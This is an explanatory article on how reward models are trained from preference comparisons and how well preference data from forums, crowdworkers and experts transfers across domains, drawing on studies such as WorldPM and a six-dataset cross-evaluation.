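# Does preference data from one domain transfer to reward models for another?

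## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what counts as another domain

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer to a prompt a single score, meant to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants and to choose among an assistant's draft answers. The reward model learns from comparisons, in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons come from a source domain, such as everyday chat requests, an internet forum or a panel of doctors, but the finished model often has to score answers from a different domain, called the target domain. Preference transfer is how much the source comparisons help in the target domain.

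### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected, without numerical scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that data is collected this way because a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often say with confidence which of two answers is more accurate or safer.

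Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses that list to predict the next token. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard change, which is to replace the last layer with a linear layer that maps the numbers for the final token to a single value, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The new layer can still use what the language model learned earlier about medicine or Python, which is one reason to expect any transfer between domains.

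Training fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being picked by the rater. Equal scores would give each answer a 50% chance. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is about 0.37 if the rater picked A and about 1.17 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each step widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, with the strongest adjustment for pairs the model currently scores in the wrong order.

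Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Chance is 50%, and the highest achievable accuracy is usually well below 100% because people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and the two sittings were independent, participants would have made their more usual choice 80% of the time in each sitting, and a model that perfectly predicted the usual choice would score 80%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent errors of a model with 75% accuracy may come from inconsistent human choices.

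A trained reward model has two main uses, both involving the policy, the language model that writes the answers. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In policy training, reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty with strength β keeps it close to a reference version. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the ideal outcome, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference version times e^(r/β). With the scores above, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 2.2 when β is 1 and about 3,000 when β is 0.1.

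Best-of-N therefore only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that any transformation of the scores that keeps their ranking is good enough for choosing among sampled answers. Policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model that works well for one use can work badly for the other.

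### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4, which still yields 69%. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 1.2 on a tax question and 0.4 on an asthma question don't show which answer is better. This is mostly harmless, since best-of-N and policy training both compare answers to the same prompt.

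Transfer can fail because different scoring rules can fit the same labels. In a medical example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, the rater prefers a cautious answer that states its uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. A rule that rewards caveats and a rule that rewards length both fit this label. The rules would disagree on other pairs, such as a long answer without the caveat and a short answer with it, but if the training data contain no such pair, the loss doesn't favor either rule. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general limit that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

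Reward models that are about equally accurate on pairs from their training source can still behave differently on other data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then trained each copy five times on the same preference pairs, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out pairs from the same source, the standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy was under one percentage point for both summarisation and dialogue. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 fresh answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Those models were small by current standards (at most 3 billion parameters), but more recent work also found disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models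 on one dataset and found that their scores for identical answers differed by much more than a constant offset.

### Four things that can change

People usually name a domain by its subject, such as "medicine" or "code", but subject is only the most visible of at least four properties that can differ between source and target preference pairs. Prompts within one subject also vary more than its name suggests. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a website to put their own questions to two AI models and choose the better answer. Only a third of the questions resembled the factual recall of medical exams. The rest concerned treatment choices, individual cases, letters to patients, billing codes and the like.

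The source of the answers also matters. Forum users write differently from language models, and language models write differently from one another. The answers that the reward model scores can shift even when the prompts stay the same, because training changes the policy that writes them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an upper bound on the resulting error. The bound contains the reward model's error on its own training distribution and a coefficient that grows as the policy's answers move away from that distribution. A reward model with a small error on its training distribution can therefore have a large error after enough policy training.

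Preference labels also depend on the annotators and their instructions. For its data on helpfulness and harmlessness, the AI company Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what the two words mean, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, annotators with degrees in science or engineering had to put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. The same two answers could easily receive opposite labels under these two approaches.

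The last of the four is surface style. Le, Cao and colleagues compared six public preference datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). The preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data average 56 tokens, while those in HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, average 389. The longer answer is preferred 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 34% of the time in RAIL, a dataset about responsible behaviour. A reward model can learn a style bias from these patterns, which means it scores an answer by length, formatting, politeness or similar features beyond what they add to its quality.

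In practice, these properties tend to vary together. Le and colleagues note that their six datasets differ in prompts, answer sources, styles and labelling policies all at once, so they don't attribute drops in accuracy from one dataset to another to any single factor. The same caution applies to most of the evidence on transfer. The transfer gap is roughly the accuracy a model loses by learning from the source domain instead of the target, and it doesn't identify the cause of that loss.

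### New material or a new standard

The cause matters because it determines whether more source data can help. In an input shift, the reward model scores new material, but the standard of judgement stays the same. In a change of standard, the people whose preferences count in the target domain would rank the same answers differently from the source annotators. New subjects and new answer sources are mainly input shifts, while new annotators or instructions can change the standard. A change in style can be either. For example, long answers may be rare in the source data, or the two groups may disagree about whether longer answers are better.

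A reward model might have to rank answers to a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take as well. (The combination raises the risk of bleeding.) Its source comparisons might concern household chemicals, with raters who, like clinicians, reject any answer that calls a dangerous combination safe. If there are only a few hundred pairs, all about bleach, a crude rule tied to the vocabulary of cleaning products may fit the labels as well as the rule the raters used. If pairs about mushrooms, ladders and car batteries are added, the crude rule starts to fail on the training data, while a rule against false reassurance still fits. That rule also ranks the warfarin answers correctly, provided the underlying language model has learned the pharmacology. In this example, more source data, or at least more varied source data, helps with an input shift.

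Now suppose both answers are correct. Answer A explains the interaction and the monitoring it would require; answer B advises against ibuprofen in two friendly sentences and suggests asking a pharmacist. Say that 70% of casual users prefer B and 80% of clinicians prefer A. A reward model trained to the lowest possible loss on the casual users' labels would score B higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a hundred labels on this pair, the estimate of the 70% would be accurate to within about nine points either way, and with ten thousand, to within about one, but B would stay ahead. Training on the clinicians' labels would instead give a gap of 1.39 in A's favor. Pooling the two groups would produce a compromise that depends on their weights, because r(x, y) has one value for each answer, whoever reads it. Naming the intended reader in the prompt would remove the contradiction, but the model would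 still need some evidence of what that reader wants.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, built a dataset with this structure. Their motivating example is a question about the most valuable films, which calls for an answer about acting and cinematography at a film seminar but about revenue at a business event. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet, and labelled each answer as the preferred one in its own domain. The researcher's answer is therefore preferred to the manager's in the academic data but not in the business data. A single scoring rule must get that pair wrong in one of the two domains, however many examples it is trained on. The contradiction is total only because the labels are simulated, since real groups of people share many preferences.

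*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) estimates how much preference labels depend on who judges. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers, so any difference between the groups comes from the judges. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd gave different labels (counting ties) on 23.6% and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. A reward model that reproduced the crowd's labels perfectly would therefore rank the experts' loser first on about one in eleven of these pairs. Jha regards 9.2% as a floor because unanimous pairs are easier; over all 10,461 pairs, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split groups are counted. The experts hardly share a single standard either, since the two on each pair disagreed half the time. Labels from AI systems do not resolve the disagreement, since all three AI judges agreed more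 often with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

The overlap looks smaller in some specialised fields. For emotional-support answers, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found moderate agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating (0.41 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and lay raters agreed little with one another. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same chatbot answers to 30 patient questions. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The study is small and the groups used different rating scales, so it suggests that the two groups' standards conflict but doesn't establish how often their preferences would reverse.

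Experts do not judge answers by accuracy alone. Wu and colleagues report that when clinicians on MedArena gave a reason for their choice, about a third cited depth and detail and only about a fifth cited accuracy. Clinicians may like much of what general raters like, and to that extent general comparisons transfer.

### Scarce experts and plentiful votes

Transfer matters because the alternative, training on expert comparisons from the target domain, is expensive. MedArena took about eight months to collect 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair. Lay voters on the general-purpose site LM Arena typically spend a few seconds. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, used three expert annotators per example and offered them $250 an hour, but still listed finding capable annotators as a key challenge. At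 $250 an hour and 2.5 minutes per pair, a label from three experts would cost about $31, and ten thousand such labels would cost over $300,000.

General preference data (comparisons over mixed everyday requests) and votes on public forums are far more plentiful than expert comparisons. Wang and colleagues assembled about 15 million preference pairs from votes on a single network of question-and-answer sites, more than nine thousand for every comparison on MedArena. The practical question is how much of an expert standard a reward model can learn from such data, and how many expert comparisons it needs to learn the rest.

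## Votes on internet forums as training for general judgement

People vote on forum answers to help later readers with the same bug or homework problem. Two large experiments, from 2021 and 2025, tested whether a reward model trained on data from these votes could learn judgement that carries over to other requests.

### The 2021 experiment

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a training stage between ordinary language modelling and training on a small preference dataset. It used 5.8 million preference pairs from StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia, where a repaired passage was preferred to the suspected vandalism it replaced. They scored each StackExchange answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted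 it. An answer with 7 upvotes therefore ranked above one with 3, but answers with 8 and 7 tied and produced no pair.

They then fine-tuned models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human rankings of summaries, on HellaSwag (a commonsense test of picking the most sensible continuation of a scene) and on five sets of ethical judgements. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the earlier training on forum data clearly raised accuracy in models above roughly a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

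The gain depended on how the model was trained in the forum stage. Training with the preference loss alone helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but with more pairs the model did worse than if it had skipped the forum stage. The harm disappeared when Askell and colleagues also trained the model to predict the text of each preferred answer. They suspected that a model trained with the preference loss alone learns "trivial" features, such as length and the frequency of certain tokens, which are little use elsewhere.

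Coarse labels also transferred better than rankings. The team attached the word GOOD or BAD to each answer and trained the model to score the right label higher, instead of training it to score answer A above answer B. On average this added about 5 points of accuracy at 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points at 5,000. Their explanation is that a model that has learned one forum's ranking has to unlearn it before it can learn a different one.

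An experiment tested this idea with 676 two-letter symbols placed in a random order. Models first learned a version of the order scrambled by 10 to 640 random swaps, then learned the original order. They learned the original more slowly when the first version had more swaps, and past a certain number of swaps, they learned it more slowly than a model with no scrambled training. Because the symbols never changed, this negative transfer came only from the change in the standard for ordering them.

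Transfer also depended on where the answers came from. When the team replaced the losing Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model, transfer to HellaSwag improved a good deal, probably because all the wrong answers in HellaSwag are machine-written as well.

Each of these tests used held-out examples from the same dataset as the fine-tuning pairs, so the experiment measured only how much earlier training on forum votes helped a model that was then fine-tuned for the test dataset. It couldn't show whether a forum-trained model can judge unfamiliar answers without fine-tuning, or whether the benefit would carry over to a third dataset. In 2021, few preference datasets or reward-model benchmarks existed that could have answered either question.

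### A mathematics board against the whole site

Wang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, addressed both questions in May 2025 with WorldPM. For each forum question, they paired two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). On StackExchange, they counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. Most StackExchange posts have only one reply and so yield no pair.

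The team trained separate models on pairs with narrow and wide vote margins, and concluded that the margin doesn't matter. That holds for predicting the choices of chatbot users, where models trained on margins of one or two votes reached 63.1% accuracy and those trained on margins of eleven or more reached 62.5%. It holds less well on two general benchmarks. From the narrowest to the widest margin, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.2% on RewardBench and fell from 75.2% to 71.1% on RM-Bench.

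They next compared sources by training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 800,000 pairs from each forum and then on separate parts of StackExchange. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. PPE-Human consists of votes by LM Arena users. PPE-Objective pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on questions from five benchmarks that cover mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following. GPT-4 labelled the pairs in RMB, with human checks. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix chat, safety and reasoning tasks.

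| Source of training pairs | PPE-Human | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE-Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) only | 63.3 | 83.3 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| All other boards | 62.7 | 85.7 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 62.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
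| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 |

A reward model trained only on votes on mathematics answers predicted Arena users' choices as well as one trained on votes from the whole network, and scored within about a point of that model on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic".

The match on PPE-Human is fairly weak evidence, because good reward models all score within a few points of one another on that test. ArmoRM, an open reward model that the team used as a reference, scored 60.2%, and Athene-70B, a much larger one, scored 66.4%. The same Qwen base model scored 62% to 63% after training on HelpSteer2, a small set of carefully annotated comparisons. The RewardBench and RM-Bench results are better evidence, because scores on those tests differ much more between sources of training data.

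The choice of forum made far more difference than the choice of board. This may be partly because votes on Quora follow answer quality less closely than votes on StackExchange. When the team used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to remove pairs in which it scored the losing answer higher, the Quora-trained model rose from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench, while the StackExchange-trained model rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. The team attributes this difference to StackExchange's stricter quality control.

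However, filtering keeps only the labels that match the filtering model's judgements, so some of Quora's improvement may come from that model rather than from Quora's voters. The discarded StackExchange pairs show the same effect in reverse. A model trained on the pairs that most strongly contradicted the filter's judgements ranked 84% of RewardBench pairs the wrong way round. Those training pairs reverse the filter's judgements, so a model trained on them would end up reversed whatever the voters had in mind. The team nevertheless takes the result as a sign that the discarded votes reflect genuine preferences rather than noise.

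### Fifteen million pairs and three kinds of test

The team used only StackExchange data for the main runs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on twelve test sets.

Three of the sets are adversarial: the rejected answer reads well but contains an inserted factual error, drifts off topic or leaves something out. On all three, at every model size, the loss fell as a power law, by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of the data. The forum-trained models reached around 90% accuracy on two of the sets without fine-tuning. Models could plausibly learn to spot such flaws from StackExchange, where fluent answers to a slightly different question are common and tend to get few votes.

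The six objective sets have checkable answers and cover code, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Results on them depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on short programming tasks and instruction following, but its loss rose on harder sets, including GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. A vote shows which answer is better but not why, and a model that can't follow the mathematics is unlikely to work out the reason.

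The subjective sets contain choices by Arena users, ratings by HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness. More forum data didn't help on any of them. The loss levelled off early or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion one.

Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while Arena users and GPT-4 continued to favour both, so becoming more neutral about style lowered the models' scores. A regression that separates style from content partly supports this explanation. After controlling for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the two human-labelled sets, though it still trailed slightly on GPT-4's labels. More forum data still brought no improvement, and the team leaves the reason as an open question.

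This explanation doesn't fit HelpSteer2 well. Adjusting for style barely changed the results there, yet the loss still didn't fall with more data, so something other than length and formatting must be limiting the models. The model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* suggests more broadly that a subjective verdict averages many dimensions, and that forum training improves the match on some while worsening it on others. This is plausible but hard to test, because the team measured only length and formatting.

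Results on safety tests were mixed. The models still recognised truly harmful answers, but late in training their loss rose on questions that only sound dangerous, such as ones about weapons in a video game. On RMB's harmlessness set, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss rose with more data, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss fell.

The team also reports a "moment of epiphany" at about 12.6 million pairs, when the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. They interpret this as the model discovering a more general way to represent preferences. The drop was seen only once, in one run, and substantial benefits for later fine-tuning had already appeared by 5 million pairs.

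### Length comes first

The forum runs also show the order in which a reward model learns. Wang and colleagues split held-out StackExchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model correctly ranked 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second, which a preference for length gets wrong, rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data.

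Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange, so a reward model that ignored length completely would lose information. But the trained models' rankings correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. This excess shrank with more data and larger models, as did a weaker bias toward Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type).

This fits Askell and colleagues' suspicion about trivial features and suggests that scale is one remedy. One training pair shows how the correction works, because a rule that rewards length gets the pair wrong. Someone on the physics board asked whether a lone planet that always keeps the same face to its star could have gravity. A short reply explaining that anything with mass has gravity got four votes, and a rambling reply several times as long got none.

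The same shift appeared in best-of-N sampling. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, and models at various stages of training on forum votes each chose one. The chosen answers became shorter as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter model.

The measured benefit of more training data and a larger model depended on the judge. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, but Arena Hard's is instructed to write its own answer first and then look for helpfulness, relevance and concision, while AlpacaEval's picks the output that is best "from a human perspective". On Arena Hard, results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs, and the larger model was well ahead. On AlpacaEval, the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.6 million pairs, or 4% of the data. AlpacaEval scores also closely followed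 answer length, and the larger model's advantage appeared only after a correction for length.

### Fine-tuning with and without the forum stage

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on forum votes helps a model that then learns from curated comparisons. They fine-tuned models on three preference datasets, starting from either the plain language model or the forum-trained one. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's pairwise accuracy, corrected for style, first without the forum stage and then with it.

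| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users' choices (PPE-Human) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Well-written but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
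| Inserted factual errors (RM-Bench) | 81.0 → 82.2 | 80.2 → 79.5 | 85.7 → 84.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The forum stage helps less as the curated dataset grows. Averaged over the eight tests with checkable answers, it added 5.2 points with HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs), 3.3 with UltraFeedback (100,000) and 0.8 with RLHFlow (800,000). It also lowered scores more often, on one of the team's 18 accuracy tests with HelpSteer2, five with UltraFeedback and seven with RLHFlow. Most losses are around a point or less, and the team reports one figure per setting, so some are probably noise. The three datasets also differ in more than size, so size may not explain the whole trend.

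When curated data is scarce, the forum stage considerably reduces the number of curated comparisons needed. The 72-billion-parameter model predicted Arena users' choices better with the forum stage and 7,000 curated pairs than with 100,000 curated pairs and no forum stage (66.7% against 65.1%). The model trained on 800,000 curated pairs still did better, at 68.1%.

For the 7-billion model, the average gain on checkable answers was smaller with little curated data (2.6 points with HelpSteer2) but shrank less with a lot (1.6 points with RLHFlow). With HelpSteer2, however, the forum stage lowered the model's accuracy on instruction following from 58.8% to 57.3%. With RLHFlow, the answers it selected from 64 candidates scored 51.0 on AlpacaEval with the forum stage and 53.2 without it, although correcting for length removed the difference.

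Some of the benefit comes from reducing style bias. Without style correction, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 ranked 63.8% of the OffsetBias pairs correctly, and the forum stage raised this to 82.4%, a gain of 18.6 points. With style correction, the gain was 7.7 points, from 78.9% to 86.6%. More than half of the uncorrected gain therefore came from relying less on length and formatting.

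Fine-tuning can also weaken this protection. The forum-trained models spotted inserted factual errors about 90% of the time before fine-tuning, but the 72-billion-parameter model spotted only 80% to 85% afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features and pulls the model towards the level of the new dataset. Qwen still recommends fine-tuning the model for a particular task rather than using it as is. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback as a baseline and called it state of the art.

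### Shared preferences or shared correctness

The mathematics board is the strongest evidence that preferences transfer across domains, but the comparison with the programming board changed only the subject. The two StackExchange boards share nearly everything else, including the voting system, the general approach to moderation, and the habit of answering a precise question with a worked explanation. The comparison shows that the subject of the source pairs hardly matters when those things are fixed. It doesn't show that people everywhere apply the same standard. Training on the same number of Reddit votes gave 55.1% on PPE-Human, not far above chance.

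A likely link between the StackExchange boards and the benchmarks is that both favor correct answers. In one training pair, the question is whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on all real numbers. The answer with 16 votes gives a counterexample. The one with 6 votes opens with "Yes, it's possible" and then adds a condition that not every such function meets. A model that learns to predict thousands of votes like these learns something about checking claims, which helps on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE-Objective.

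Scores on adversarial and objective tests improved with more votes, but scores on subjective tests did not. With HelpSteer2, the stage of training on forum votes added 5.2 points to the 72-billion-parameter model's score on checkable answers, but only 1.9 on Arena users' choices and 0.8 on GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness.

Users sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. In one Arena pair, the user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user preferred an invalid proof to an answer with a valid counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). The forum-trained model scored the counterexample higher, at 0.76 against −1.84, which counts as a mistake on the benchmark.

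If correctness explains most of the transfer, reward models should do poorly when both answers are equally correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tests this with 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. This average is approximate because two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The paper did not test WorldPM. Some reward models can judge taste in writing, since the best of three that write out their reasoning before choosing got 81.8% on the English pairs.

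Forum votes can teach a reward model about taste as well as correctness, provided the voters are judging taste. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes on short stories from a Reddit forum where members write to a shared prompt. A reward model trained on 43,827 pairs agreed with the voters on 78% of newer, held-out pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose AI judge tested. The training and test pairs came from the same forum, so this result doesn't measure transfer between domains.

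How researchers build the pairs also affects what a model can learn. An early comment collects votes for longer than a late one, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, then balanced the pairs for length. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not balanced for length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model usually chose the longer story. Wang and colleagues describe no control for posting time, so some of WorldPM's 15 million labels probably reflect who answered first.

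The notes to Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (2023), which holds 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums, warn that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, for instance if it is trained on cooking questions and tested on cars. They give no figures, and the warning is based on models with at most 3 billion parameters. In WorldPM, forum training also did little for objective judgement at that size. The warning also concerns predicting another forum's votes, which is a different task from general judgement. Predicting votes on a car forum requires knowledge of cars and of what its members like, whereas a model can do well on a general benchmark by detecting that an answer is wrong or irrelevant.

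One WorldPM result doesn't fit the view that forum votes teach a reward model only to recognise correct answers. The team trained QwQ-32B with two versions of a reward model. Both were fine-tuned on in-house comparisons, but only one had first been trained on forum votes. With that version, QwQ-32B's score on an in-house creative writing test rose from 73.5 to 78.1, a bigger gain than in mathematics (60.1 to 62.4) but smaller than in code (56.6 to 64.5). The in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, so the judge was an AI system instructed to value relevance and concision. The forum votes may therefore have taught the reward model to recognise better writing, or merely to give lower scores to stories that stray from the prompt. Training on forum pairs in which both answers are correct, and testing on writing pairs in which both stories keep to the prompt, would help to distinguish these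 explanations.

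## Six helpfulness and harmlessness datasets tested on one another

The WorldPM team tested its forum-trained models on benchmarks but didn't compare them with models trained on each benchmark's own kind of data, so the results don't show how much accuracy a model loses by training on a different kind. Le and colleagues made that comparison in May 2026, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and from the other two in its category.

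Le and colleagues mainly study weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one, and the comparison across datasets is a by-product. To measure how much worse large models perform when trained on these labels, they also trained large models on the datasets' original labels, which they call gold labels. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from these gold-label models, one set built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the other on Qwen3-8B.

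### The datasets

| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs | Source of the answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 2,332 | An undisclosed language model | Crowdworkers |
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 915 | 17 language models | Three to five screened annotators per pair |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 1,728 | Several language models | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 2,298 | An undisclosed language model | Crowdworkers |
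| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 1,222 | Small Llama models tuned to follow instructions | People and AI together |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 973 | Not stated | Several responsible-AI criteria |

Anthropic's two datasets date from 2022 and have a mixed reputation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rate the datasets' quality as poor because the answers came from a few models that are weak by current standards and the crowdworkers had limited quality control. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an outside audit, also reported quality problems and faults in the concept of harmlessness behind the data.

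Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA built HelpSteer3 with much stricter checks. Annotators rated each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and wrote a short reason. For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. Agreement among the remaining ratings is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, though it would have been lower before this filtering. The full release has 40,476 pairs. Le and colleagues used fewer in their experiment, which suggests that they included only the general portion and left out the pairs on science, code and languages other than English.

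UltraFeedback takes its prompts from many existing collections and its labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 labels are cheap, but they include GPT-4's mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 ranks only 86% of RewardBench pairs correctly.

The prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF are mostly machine-written and cover 19 kinds of harm, from cybercrime to animal abuse. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) generated eleven answers to each prompt and selected good ones that differed from one another. Their annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a refusal can be preferred for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. The full release has 166,800 preference comparisons, but Le and colleagues list 26,874. That is exactly half their figure for UltraFeedback, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

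RAIL is the least documented of the six. Le and colleagues cite *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025) for it, but that paper presents a way to score AI behaviour on eight dimensions, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and contains no preference pairs.

### Accuracy at home and away

The next two tables give the Llama models' pairwise accuracy in per cent. Each row is a training dataset and each column a test dataset, with the home results in bold.

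| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.3** | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | **72.6** | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | **77.3** |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.5** | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | **89.3** | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | **91.1** |

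The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3's own test and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. That drop of 18.4 points overstates the loss in accuracy from training on a different dataset, because Anthropic Helpful is harder for any model to predict. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own pairs scores only 72.6% on it. The transfer gap is the difference between the two models' scores on Anthropic Helpful, 72.6 − 61.0, or 11.7 points before rounding. The other 6.7 points come from the difference between the tests.

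A gap of 11.7 points is large on this test. Training on the test's own dataset scores 22.6 points above guessing, while training on HelpSteer3 scores 11.0 above, about half as much.

Comparing only models' accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on can also mislead. The PKU-trained model gets 81.2% on RAIL, 9.9 points below the model trained on RAIL. The RAIL-trained model gets a lower score on Anthropic Harmless, 70.2%, but this is only 2.3 points below the model trained on that dataset.

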